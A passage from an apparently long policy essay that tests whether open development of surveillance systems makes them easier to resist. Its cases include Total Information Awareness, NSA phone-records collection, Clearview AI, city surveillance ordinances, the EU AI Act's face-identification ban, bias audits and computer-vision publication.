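The National Research Council concluded that Congress had driven the work out of public view and stopped the research on protecting privacy. The Council took its account of the transfer from Harris's article, so it doesn't independently confirm what he found. Its conclusion may also make the open program look more protective of privacy than it was. The auditors noted that DARPA's three main contracts for the system required no work on privacy, although the agency was paying for some separately. Congress did restrict the surviving tools to military operations abroad and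 to foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens, but the public couldn't check whether agencies complied.

TIA's publicity did not make people more willing to accept similar projects. When journalists learned in 2006 of Tangram, an intelligence data-mining system, they compared it with TIA (e.g., Waterman 2006, *Total Information Lives Again*). The name had become a quick way to explain to readers why they should worry. Critics of open development would expect publicity to make such projects easier to accept, but TIA is an imperfect test of their argument because so many people distrusted its sponsor.

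### Phone records that nobody could debate

On 17 July 2003, while Congress was still debating TIA, the administration briefed four leaders of the congressional intelligence committees on the NSA's secret surveillance. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, sent Vice President Cheney a handwritten letter the same day. He wrote that Poindexter's project had "sprung to mind" as he thought about the briefing, according to emptywheel's *TIA and TSP Timing*. Secrecy rules stopped him from consulting his staff or a lawyer, so he put a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope and kept it in the Senate committee's secure offices. The Washington Times (2005) reported that the committee's Republican chairman later disputed that Rockefeller had been as worried as he claimed.

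President Bush had authorized the surveillance in October 2001. One part collected records of nearly everyone's phone calls, showing who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. An analyst would start with a suspicious number, find every number in contact with it, and then repeat the step twice with the new numbers. If each phone had been in touch with 40 others and none of the contacts overlapped, a single search would take in more than 65,000 numbers (40 + 1,600 + 64,000).

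Starting in 2006, a court that meets in secret approved the NSA's collection of phone records, renewing its approval about every 90 days. The judges could refuse, but they relied on the NSA to tell them what it was doing. In January 2009 they learned that the agency had been automatically checking each day's records against a list of about 17,800 phone numbers, only about 1,900 of which met the court's standard for suspicion. The court then restricted the searches for several months.

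The public could have learned of the collection much earlier than 2013. In May 2006 USA Today reported that the NSA was building a database of domestic calls. Wyden told Newsweek that in Hayden's public statements "there was never any mention of establishing a domestic database". But two of the phone companies denied the story, the government did not confirm it, and public attention faded. In a Washington Post and ABC News poll that month, 63% of Americans said such a programme was acceptable, while in a Newsweek poll 53% said it went too far, so it is hard to tell what the public would have done with better information.

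Without official confirmation, opponents had trouble challenging the surveillance in court. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a different NSA programme, five to four, because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their communications, and the government would not tell them whether it was. Four months later The Guardian published an order, leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that required Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. The American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, sued within a week.

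In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law the government had relied on did not authorize the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. Congress passed the USA Freedom Act the following month, and bulk collection stopped that November. Under the act, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could ask for those linked to particular numbers. It still collected more than 500 million records in 2017 from 40 targets. The agency had stopped using this power by 2019, after technical faults gave it records it had no right to hold. The power expired in 2020.

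Publicity also lowered support. Pew Research Center found that approval of the government's collection of phone and internet data fell from 50% in July 2013 to 40% the following January. Meanwhile, a government privacy board found no terrorism investigation in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome. The public learned this only because the leak had prompted the board's review.

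A former official who had been close to both efforts told Government Executive that Hayden kept his distance from TIA because he feared it would lead people to ask what the NSA was doing. This is one unnamed person's opinion of Hayden's motives, but if it is right, Hayden thought a similar public programme would increase resistance to his own secret one, which is the opposite of what the fourth premise predicts.

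### The face search that large companies did not sell

In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, said the company had built software to identify strangers from a photograph and decided not to release it. He called it the only technology Google had built and then held back, and predicted that some other company would release similar software. Facebook engineers later built an app that named colleagues when an employee pointed a phone at them, but the company kept it for internal use.

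These decisions kept face search away from the public for some years, so people outside the companies had little to protest about, but they also had no way to enforce the restraint. In February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta, Facebook's parent company, planned to add face recognition to its smart glasses, and that an internal memo had suggested launching while campaign groups were busy with other political concerns. Whoever wrote the memo evidently thought resistance was a real barrier but that the company could get around it.

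Clearview AI was the kind of company Schmidt had predicted. Hoan Ton-That, a programmer, and Richard Schwartz, a former aide to New York's mayor, started it in 2017. Its software copied photographs of people from Facebook, YouTube and millions of other websites, which generally forbade this. A police officer could upload a picture of a stranger and get back other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages they came from. Ton-That has said he relied on published academic work on face recognition, but nobody had developed the system itself in public, and no benign sponsor had first made such a system familiar to the public.

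Clearview AI gave police officers free trials, and some signed up without telling their chiefs. The company became widely known in January 2020, when Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported that it had three billion pictures and that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had used it in the previous year. Hill had heard of it because the Atlanta police had released a memo by the company's lawyer in response to a public-records request. When Hill asked officers to search for a picture of her, Clearview's staff phoned them to ask whether they were talking to the press.

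Within a week, New Jersey's attorney general told police there to stop using Clearview's app. Some American cities had already banned police face recognition, but Clearview now faced opponents in many countries. It withdrew from Canada in 2020, and privacy commissioners there later ruled that it had broken the law. Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined it more than €95 million in total, most of which it has shown no sign of paying. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet.

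American lawsuits cost the company more. In 2022 it settled a case under an Illinois law that requires consent before companies take people's faceprints. It agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide, and to stop serving police in Illinois for five years. It couldn't afford to pay damages in another set of cases, so in March 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave the people whose faces it had copied a 23% stake in the company. The stake was then worth about $52 million, and its value should rise if police buy more searches.

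Police demand for Clearview has also grown. Its co-founder, Hoan Ton-That, said that searches rose by 26% the day after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In 2023 he said American police had run almost a million searches in total, and the following year the company said two million. These are the company's own numbers, but government contracts also show continuing demand. ICE signed a $3.75 million contract in September 2025, and CBP agreed in February 2026 to pay $225,000 for a year's access. By then Clearview was advertising a database of more than 60 billion pictures, about 20 times as many as when the public first heard of it.

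Clearview built its system quietly and was still able to promote benign uses after its exposure. From March 2022 it gave Ukraine free access to help identify dead soldiers and possible infiltrators, and it publicized cases in which police had used the system to find children who were being abused. Many people would welcome these uses, which may have made the product seem more respectable. Critics of open development could find some support in this, but if benign uses do make a technology acceptable, a company can advertise them whether or not it developed the technology openly.

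### Who could object, and when

| | Total Information Awareness | Phone records | Clearview AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | January 2002 | October 2001 | 2017 |
| Time until a serious public challenge | 10 months | 4½ years to the first press report, almost 12 to proof | About 3 years, including about a year of selling to police |
| Who could object before then | Anyone who read about it | Judges of a secret court, and a few members of Congress who could not speak publicly | Police officers, investors and others the company had told |
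| What survived | Software, at an NSA research unit, without the privacy tools | Requests about particular numbers, until about 2019 | The company, its database and its police customers |

By the time the public could object to Clearview, detectives across the country had used it to solve cases and could tell reporters so. By 2013, the NSA could cite years of court approvals. TIA had 320 users by August 2003, in agencies trying out its tools. Some found it useful, including interrogators at Guantanamo Bay who used it to compare detainees' statements. But no police chief or prosecutor had come to depend on it, and Congress risked little politically by stopping it publicly.

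The cases differed in funding as well as openness. TIA depended on annual funding from Congress, so its opponents could end it by winning one budget negotiation. Clearview had private investors and thousands of potential customers, each of which could decide for itself whether to do business with the company. If a company had funded DARPA's work, the public outcry in 2002 might have achieved no more than the one in 2020. A secret programme could also have ended early if its budget committee was hostile and knew what it was funding.

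None of the three supports the fourth premise. People resisted TIA as soon as they paid attention to it, and could not resist the other two until someone exposed them. The comparison does not help when the alternative to open development is that nobody builds the capability. This seems to have been true of face search for the public during part of the 2010s, because the companies best able to offer it chose not to.

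### Programmes that stayed secret

The history of secret programmes includes only those that somebody discovered. This selection bias makes secrecy look less effective than it is.

Suppose 100 secret programmes begin in the same year, and outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering each one in any given year. The programmes will stay hidden for ten years on average. But a historian who looks after ten years will know of only about 65, and those will have stayed hidden for an average of about 4.6 years, because the 35 or so the historian has missed are the ones that have lasted longest.

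At least one case suggests that real programmes can last much longer than the ones in the table did. In 1975 Senate investigators with access to classified files examined Project SHAMROCK, under which telegraph companies had been giving the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams since 1945. It ended after 30 years, and only because Congress began asking questions.

The record of open programmes is also incomplete. An agency may drop a plan after one angry public meeting, or not propose it because the director expects such a meeting. Neither makes national news, so nobody counts these successes for openness. People may also have come to accept an open system so completely that no journalist thinks its later uses are worth a story. That would be the best evidence for the critics, but it would be very hard to find by looking for scandals.

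One way around the problem is to ask every agency what it is doing, whether or not anyone has complained. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, tried this after the controversy over TIA. It found 199 data-mining projects operating or planned, 122 of which used personal information, according to ASIS International's *Digging Deeper into Data Mining* (2004). Most had attracted none of the attention that TIA did. The count was incomplete because the CIA and the NSA did not respond.

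## What openness lets outsiders see and stop

The General Accounting Office could ask federal agencies about their data mining, but it could not make the CIA or the NSA answer. Since 2016, some American cities and counties have gone further with their own police, passing laws that require officials to list their surveillance tools, explain them in public and ask permission to use them. These laws have been in place for several years, so they are a good way to check whether publicity helps people stop misuse.

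### Four steps and what each one needs

Defenders of openness expect that outsiders will learn that a system exists, test it, object to it, and get it changed or stopped. Publicity alone is not enough for any of these steps.

Outsiders usually need a disclosure law or a right to see records to learn that a system exists. Many police departments do not report that they use ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that listens for gunfire, so people usually find out through records requests. *Police Behavior Patterns Through Radio Analysis* (2026) describes another method, searching police radio traffic for the words officers use when an alert comes in. Sellers can also demand secrecy. Fidler (2020), in *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws*, found that only three of the 14 places banned nondisclosure agreements with surveillance companies.

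Checking police claims takes time, expertise and raw records. Southerland's *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance* describes how the nine unpaid volunteers on the Privacy Advisory Commission in Oakland, California, checked the emails police had offered to justify keeping number-plate records for two years. They found that most searches took place within 48 hours of the plate being recorded. Berkeley's police oversight board complained in a draft letter, published by the city, that police reports had repeated a camera company's assurances about data and left out qualifications. Few residents could do this work, since the documents can be very long. In Seattle, the policy for one set of plate readers ran to 353 pages.

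Objectors need someone who is required to respond to them. Illinois and Chicago could not get a ruling on Mobile Fortify because they lacked standing. Eight of the 14 localities Fidler studied gave residents at least a limited right to sue.

Finally, someone must have the power to stop the project. Congress could end Total Information Awareness because it controlled the program's funding, but Oakland's commission can only advise the city council.

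Suppose each of the four steps succeeds 70% of the time when the previous one has succeeded. Outsiders would then stop only about 24% (0.7⁴) of the systems they should stop. That is still better than with a system that stays secret, where they never get past the first step.

### How the surveillance ordinances work

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) began campaigning for these laws in 2016 under the name Community Control Over Police Surveillance. The ACLU of Wisconsin counts 26 jurisdictions that have passed one.

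Typically, a department that wants a new tool writes a policy for its use and an impact report covering what the tool does, what it costs and how it might affect people's rights. The city publishes both, holds a hearing, and puts the purchase to a vote of elected members. In Oakland, the members must first consider the commission's advice and find that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are safe. After the purchase, the department reports each year on how it used the tool. In three localities, the law also provides for excluding evidence when police break the rules, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by NACDL, an association of American defence lawyers.

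The ACLU's *CCOPS Model Bill* (2024) also limits function creep by requiring a vote before officials use an existing tool "for a purpose or in a manner not previously approved". Under such a law, police in the missing-children city would need the council's approval before searching for demonstrators, and a manager who gave detectives a login without it would be breaking the law.

Police can still get equipment without buying it. Restore the Fourth's *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances* lists federal programmes, police foundations and wealthy donors that supply it, often without elected officials knowing.

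San Diego's ordinance grew out of a case much like the invented one. The city installed more than 3,000 streetlights with cameras and sensors, saying they would save energy and improve parking and traffic. People later discovered that police had used the footage to investigate crimes, according to Cities Today. After a backlash, the mayor had the cameras switched off in September 2020 until the city had an ordinance. Police then won two amendments to it, including an exemption for city employees working on behalf of federal agencies, according to Gizmodo. In 2023 the council approved 500 new streetlight cameras with plate readers, although its privacy board had voted against them.

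### How often anyone refused

Councils with these laws have hardly ever refused a proposal. *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022), a fact sheet by the Oakland privacy group Secure Justice, covers the state's first seven ordinances. Santa Clara County had introduced policies for more than 130 types of technology, and the other six places had introduced about ten each. Of these roughly 190 proposals, elected members had permanently rejected one. They usually approved proposals after making several amendments, and they had never told a department to stop using equipment it already had.

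Southerland found the same pattern in two cities. Seattle had rejected none of the technologies it had reviewed by late 2021, and Berkeley's oversight body had approved all four it reviewed. Seattle's advisers had asked the city to halve the 90-day limit on how long police kept license plate records, but the council did not change it.

The refusal rate leaves out proposals that officials withdrew. Oakland's city council had set aside a $75,000 grant for a Chamber of Commerce plan to put cameras on private property in Chinatown and share the footage with the police. The commission said it could not support the grant, and the money went to street lighting instead. While reviewing a crime-analysis tool, the commission discovered that the software could predict where crimes would happen. In January 2021 the council banned predictive policing and extended its ban on facial recognition to other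 biometric surveillance. Southerland adds that nobody may ever know how many tools the police decided not to request.

Police have often ignored the rules. Oakland's force did not carry out the required audits of its license plate readers or give the council annual reports on them. Brian Hofer sued the city in 2021 while he chaired the commission, and again in November 2025 after leaving it, as Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025) reports.

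That autumn the commission voted 4–2 against a $2.25 million contract with Flock Safety, and a council committee declined to back it, according to Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025). In December the full council approved the plan 7–1, according to Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network amid sharp privacy debate* (2025). One councilmember who had opposed the plan in committee voted for it. Hofer and another commissioner had already resigned over the city's growing emphasis on surveillance.

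### San Francisco's ban and New York's disclosure law

In 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition. The same law required a policy for every other surveillance tool. Nobody had proposed using facial recognition at the time, so the city's elected legislators were banning a tool that the police did not yet openly depend on. Oakland, Berkeley, Boston and Portland, Oregon, passed bans by the end of 2020.

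The rest of the San Francisco law has worked less well. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), an audit by the San Francisco Controller's Office, found that 31 tools in use since before the law still had no approved policy, 22 of them owned by the police. Departments can keep using old equipment until the supervisors vote on a policy, so they lose nothing by waiting. The city had assigned one full-time employee to administer the law and established 53 policies by August 2024.

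Some of the annual reports contained almost no information. In its drone report, the fire department said only that it had used them "according to policy". The police gave the number of alerts from their gunshot detectors without saying how many were correct. In nearby San Jose, where a privacy office requires such figures, the equivalent report showed that 64% of alerts were for real gunfire and 19% were false.

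San Francisco has since loosened the law. In March 2024 voters passed Proposition E, which lets police try new surveillance tools for a year without a policy and put up public cameras with only their chief's approval. It also exempts drones used in vehicle pursuits, including those with facial recognition. In December the supervisors changed the reports from yearly to every two years.

The facial recognition ban has gaps too. Departments may buy a product that includes the feature if they leave it off. The city cannot impose rules on the sheriff or district attorney that would obstruct their investigations, and both have facial recognition software. Reporters found in 2024 that the city's police had asked other agencies to run at least five face searches for them since the ban.

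A majority of San Franciscans voted for weaker controls after almost five years of public review. The campaign was about crime and police paperwork, so the result does not show that the reviews had made anyone more comfortable with surveillance.

A 2020 New York City law requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology but gives the city council no vote. In 2021 the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a local campaign group, called it the weakest law of its kind and said police had barely complied. The council tightened the disclosure rules in April 2025.

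New Yorkers temporarily stopped a police technology without having a veto over it. Their police acquired a robot dog in August 2020 for dangerous situations. Videos of it spread, people compared it to dystopian fiction, and the department ended the contract in April 2021. Two years later a new mayor brought the robots back. The critics would expect people to object less the second time, but the return may also be due to the mayor, a former police captain who strongly supported the technology.

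### Live alerts in New Orleans

New Orleans police bypassed their city's facial recognition rules without buying anything. The city banned police use of the technology in 2020, and the council relaxed the ban in 2022 at the mayor's request. An ACLU official in Louisiana told Michigan Public (2025) that the new rules allowed some facial recognition, but not live scanning by an outside organization.

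*Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) reports that Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by a former police officer, had put more than 200 facial recognition cameras on businesses and homes. When a camera recognized someone on a watchlist, the system sent an alert to officers' phones. According to Bolts, the nonprofit bought the cameras and kept the list of suspects, and its arrangement with the police was informal. The council therefore had no purchase to vote on.

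Police relied on the alerts for two years before The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed the practice. By then officers had used the system in dozens of arrests, according to The Marshall Project (2025). Project NOLA's director says he had been open about it from the start, yet the news surprised many people. A private operator can be quite open about a system without the officials who answer to voters disclosing that they use it.

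The police chief paused the alerts in April 2025, after questions from the newspaper, and then asked the council to loosen the rules. In September, Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reported that the council had put off its decision.

The ordinance gave reporters a standard to judge the police by, so the story was about a possible breach of the law and not just about new cameras. But officials responded by trying to make the practice legal. By then police had used the system in the search for ten escaped prisoners and after the New Year's attack that killed 14 people, and supporters could cite both cases. Like Clearview AI, the system had gained users and success stories before the public could debate it. This is evidence against the fourth premise, since two years of near-secrecy helped the police more than an open proposal probably would have.

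### An audit that changed products

Outsiders have also changed facial analysis software by testing it. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and grouped them by sex and skin tone. They then tested how well products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ could tell men's faces from women's. Each product was wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but did far worse on darker-skinned women.

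Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies.

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

Amazon and Kairos did about as badly in 2018 as the other three companies had at first. This suggests that publicly naming those three led them to improve, although nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos earlier. The researchers only had to submit pictures and read the answers, without access to the companies' code or model weights, so this kind of outside testing does not depend on open release.

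Some critics of facial recognition did not welcome the improvement. The programmer Nabil Hassein had already argued in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017) that Black people had no reason to want police software to recognize them better. In *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum worried that work on bias distracts people from asking whether a system should exist. Efforts to reduce bias can also intrude on privacy. In 2019, IBM released a million photographs from Flickr to help researchers build fairer software, without the knowledge of many of the photographers.

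The aftermath of the Bridges case is good evidence that a fairness test can help police defend a system. The Court of Appeal faulted South Wales Police for not finding out whether its software was biased. The force stopped routine scanning and had the National Physical Laboratory test the software. In 2023 the laboratory reported no statistically significant difference by race or sex at the match threshold the police planned to use, and the force resumed scanning.

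Errors in face recognition also give its opponents people who can sue. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 after software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. Under a 2024 settlement, the city's police may no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone. A demonstrator whom the software identifies correctly cannot sue over a mistaken identification, even if the search was improper. As the software improves, fewer people will have a case like Williams's.

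But companies did more than fix their products. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the general facial recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police. The audits' evidence of bias had helped campaigners argue against those sales for two years.

### When review nearly always ends in approval

If a council approves almost everything, its hearings may give a system respectability without restraining anyone. Southerland takes this objection seriously and notes that approval lets police answer later complaints by saying the community has already vetted the tool. An Oakland parking manager unintentionally supports the point in the Secure Justice fact sheet, where he praises the commission and says its endorsement "clearly helped our proposals sail through" the council.

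Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, try to explain why consultation often changes little. They read 22 documents about three American systems and concluded that officials record what fits their forms, such as attendance figures and concerns about data security, but the forms have no place for demands that a system should not exist. They call this the legibility trap.

One of their cases is a child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that uses software to score families for the risk of maltreatment. The county said it had sought the community's views at various meetings, including six about the project, and named staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge as participants. None of the documents shows that the families being scored took part. An ethics review commissioned for the project found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument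 against" using the most accurate tool available. Hassein and others had feared that accuracy would be used to justify such tools in this way.

Detroit police signed their facial recognition contract in 2017 without asking the city council. At a hearing in September 2020, the activist Tawana Petty said the city was using a biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A councilmember replied that crime victims wanted police to have every possible tool, and the council renewed the contract. The next year it passed a surveillance ordinance, but police can invoke an emergency exception that they interpret themselves.

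Their study is better evidence of what officials wrote than of what residents came to accept. Petty's opposition did not soften. After years of campaigning, she described herself as "beyond exhausted", which sounds more like the resignation seen among British campaigners than legitimation.

Flock's license plate readers suggest that a council's approval does not give a system lasting acceptance. The readers were common in American towns by May 2025, when 404 Media published search logs, obtained through a records request, showing that local officers had looked up cars for immigration agents. Oakland North reported that by November eight cities had paused or cancelled contracts since the summer. Mountain View, California, ended its contract after an audit found that federal agencies could see its data without the police department's knowledge. Los Angeles police dropped the company in July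 2026 (Curl, 2026, *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide*). TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) cites a Secure Justice count of 214 cities and counties that have left Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026.

Secure Justice campaigns against these cameras, and the cancellations are still few compared with the 800 contracts Flock signed in 2025. Even so, many residents who had tolerated plate readers for finding stolen cars did not accept their use for deportations. That is strong evidence against the second premise, but weaker evidence for the ordinances, because most American towns do not have one. Oakland, whose review process was the model for other cities, expanded its Flock network while other cities were leaving Flock.

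### The EU's ban on live identification

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known legal limit on police face search. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live remote identification in public places, with three exceptions:

- finding missing people, or particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
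- locating or identifying suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder and rape, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A government that wants to use an exception must first pass a national law allowing it, and may set stricter limits. Police need approval from a judge or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can start scanning first, but they must ask for approval within 24 hours, and if it is refused, they must stop and delete the data. They must also assess the effect on people's rights and notify the national regulators.

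The first exception includes searching for missing children, the purpose the public finds easiest to accept. A police force could buy live cameras for those searches and then have them in place when it wanted to scan a demonstration. Scanning the demonstration would still be banned unless the police were looking for someone covered by an exception and a judge agreed. But the police in the invented city search photographs after the event, which the ban does not cover. The Act puts those searches under its rules for high-risk systems, which are looser and take effect later.

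The European Parliament voted in 2023 for a ban without exceptions, but national governments insisted on adding some. Some campaigners concluded that the Act had given governments a guide to legalizing live scanning. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* calls the Act's safeguards vague or easy to get round and urges Britain not to copy them in its planned law. Statewatch wants a body that can refuse police requests. The Act does let judges refuse requests, so its value depends heavily on how often they do. If they approve nearly everything, they will be in the same position as Seattle's council.

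Defenders of such rules reply that people can enforce a limit only if someone has set it. Seattle is a good example. In 2020 a resident's records request revealed that police had access to Clearview AI without the approval the city's ordinance required. Investigators traced this to one detective, whom the department reprimanded, and the council brought facial recognition under the ordinance. Campaigners then persuaded the surrounding county to ban its government from using the technology.

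The EU ban will be harder to enforce. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but each country decides whether its public bodies, including the police, can be fined.

Hungary soon tested the rule. In March 2025 its parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended, an offence with a fine of about €500. That offence is far too minor for the Act's list of serious crimes. The government could argue that its system is not live because it compares still pictures, but the Act counts short delays as live to prevent such evasion. Civil liberties groups complained to the European Commission, which said it was examining the law but had announced no proceedings over it by the end of 2025. More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June despite the ban, and the police later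 said they would not fine them.

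## Whether AI researchers should publish risky work

Hungary's parliament had to change the law before police could use facial recognition on people at a Pride march. In most countries, however, authors, conferences and employers decide whether to publish methods that make such software more accurate. The EU's AI Act exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research.

Publishing goes further than the invented city's open development, because it gives the means to people whom the city's council and courts cannot control.

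Publishing risky work also affects what a profession regards as normal. A student who sees papers on tracking pedestrians win prizes at the field's main conference will reasonably conclude that such work is respectable. Engineers and reviewers then get used to the capability. Their acceptance matters because engineers who object can refuse to build a system before any resident has heard of it.

### From conference papers to patents

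In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues looked for both effects in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. *Nature* published their study in 2025. They collected more than 19,000 papers published from 1990 to 2020 at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the field's most influential conference, and more than 23,000 patents that cite those papers.

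The links came from a dataset that Matt Marx and Aaron Fuegi built by extracting references to scientific papers from patents. Manual checks showed that over 99% of the links were correct, but that the dataset included only 78% of those that existed. The study is therefore more likely to have missed real links than to have included false ones.

Six people, some computer-vision experts and some from outside the field, then read the text and figures of 100 papers and 100 patents citing them. They had drawn ten paper-patent pairs at random for each year of the 2010s. They classified each document by the most specific kind of human data it dealt with. Half of the documents had more than one reader, and the readers settled disagreements by discussion.

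| Most specific kind of data | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, mostly faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies, such as people walking or shopping | 36% | 38% |
| Places people use, such as homes, offices and roads | 18% | 16% |
| Other traces of a person's life or identity | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified "images" or "objects" | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows total 90% of papers and 86% of patents, the study's best-known figures. These rows include a paper that picks out the furniture in a picture of an office. Without places and traces, the totals are 71% and 65%.

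The team could not read all 23,000 patents, so they listed words that had indicated surveillance in the documents they had read. For each word, they checked ten patents containing it, and they dropped words that often meant something else, such as "store". They counted any patent with at least one of the remaining words as a surveillance patent, for a total of more than 11,000.

Patents cited 664 of the conference's papers from the 1990s, and surveillance patents cited half of those. For the 2010s, patents cited 2,327 papers, and surveillance patents cited 79% of them. The number of papers cited in surveillance patents therefore rose more than fivefold, from about 330 to about 1,840. Most of the increase came from patents citing about 3.5 times as many of the conference's papers overall, and the rest from surveillance patents citing a larger share of those papers. The researchers left out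 papers from 2018 and 2019 because patents usually take three or four years to appear.

The pattern extends well beyond a few institutions. Trinity College Dublin, where co-author Abeba Birhane works, lists Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon and MIT as the largest sources of papers cited in surveillance patents. But among institutions with at least ten papers cited in patents, 74% had most of those papers cited in surveillance patents. The same was true of 69% of the subfields, many of which have nothing to do with faces.

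### When "objects" are people

Kalluri and colleagues also found that some computer-vision papers refer to people as objects. One paper explicitly used "objects" to mean both things and human body parts. Another described its subject as classifying objects and never mentioned people in the text, but its first figure included the label "person sitting" in three-point type. Myra Cheng, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that this language makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for people.

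The study's main evidence of normalization is the habit of calling people "objects", and it concerns only the profession. The habit has an innocent explanation, since one word is convenient when software draws boxes around cars and pedestrians in the same way. It can still do harm, because a reviewer who reads only about objects has no reason to ask who is in the pictures. The researchers give examples of the habit but don't count how common it is. They did count words in titles, where "shape" and "edge" were typical of the 1990s and "person" and "action" of the 2010s.

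Joseph Redmon created YOLO, a popular program that detects people and objects in video in real time. In February 2020 he said he had stopped doing computer-vision research because of its military uses and the threat to privacy. Two months later, other developers released YOLOv4, a stronger version that built on his published work. Refusing to do the work would have had more effect before he published it.

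### What a patent citation cannot show

The patent links are weaker evidence of diffusion than they look. Applicants cite papers for many reasons, including to explain how their invention differs, so a cited paper may have contributed nothing to the invention. Companies also patent many things they never sell. A patent for a car that brakes for pedestrians could easily contain the same words as a patent for a system that follows a suspect through a station.

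The study's definition of surveillance is broad too, covering the collection of any data that someone could link to a person. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used a narrower measure for papers from 2015 to 2019, counting only work on tasks that someone could use to watch individuals or groups, such as facial recognition. It noted that these tasks also have harmless uses, such as tagging friends in photographs.

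A citation also can't show what would have happened without publication. Microsoft wrote many of these papers and could have used its own results without publishing them. Clearview AI is better evidence that publishing spreads risky capabilities. Its founder, a programmer, says he relied on academic papers, and it is hard to believe that such a small company would have made the same discoveries alone.

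### Photographs that could not be withdrawn

Researchers also publish data, and some have tried to withdraw it. In 2016 Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M, about 10 million photographs of some 100,000 people, copied from the web so that researchers could train face recognition. The people were supposed to be celebrities, but they included journalists and privacy scholars. The artist Adam Harvey traced who was using the pictures, and the Financial Times reported in 2019 that the users included Chinese companies that sell surveillance systems. Microsoft took the dataset down. Duke University did the same with footage of more than 2,000 people walking across its campus, after finding that its researchers had broken the terms of their ethics approval.

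In *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (2021), Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited these two datasets or an older one. They found that researchers kept using the two datasets after they were withdrawn, through copies on other websites and new datasets made from the same pictures. Developers had also shared models trained on the Microsoft photographs, sometimes under licences that allowed commercial use, which Microsoft's terms had not allowed.

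Disapproval had grown, but the pictures were just as easy to get. Part of the problem was that researchers who already had a copy could not tell from a dead link whether to stop using the dataset. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, now asks authors not to use datasets that their creators have discontinued. This gives reviewers a reason to object, but it doesn't affect companies that never submit papers.

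### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

People who defend publication usually say it also helps those trying to prevent misuse. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) worked out when this is likely to be true.

Shevlane and Dafoe ask two main questions about attackers. The first is whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from each other. The second is whether they could use it, which depends on their skill and on how much they would need beyond the paper. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people who can apply a method but could not have invented it, a middle group that Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone.

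If 1,000 groups would misuse a method, and 50 of them could invent it themselves while 250 more could build it from a paper, publishing the paper raises the number of capable groups from 50 to 300. If the authors also release a program that anyone can run, most of the other 700 can use it too. Authors can limit the harm by leaving out code or weights, although later researchers often supply them.

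The same two questions apply to defenders. It also matters whether publication will lead more people to work on a defence, whether a good defence exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

Conditions in software security usually favor publishing flaws. A company can often fix a flaw in a few weeks, the fix removes the problem completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway. So security researchers generally warn the company, wait, and then publish.

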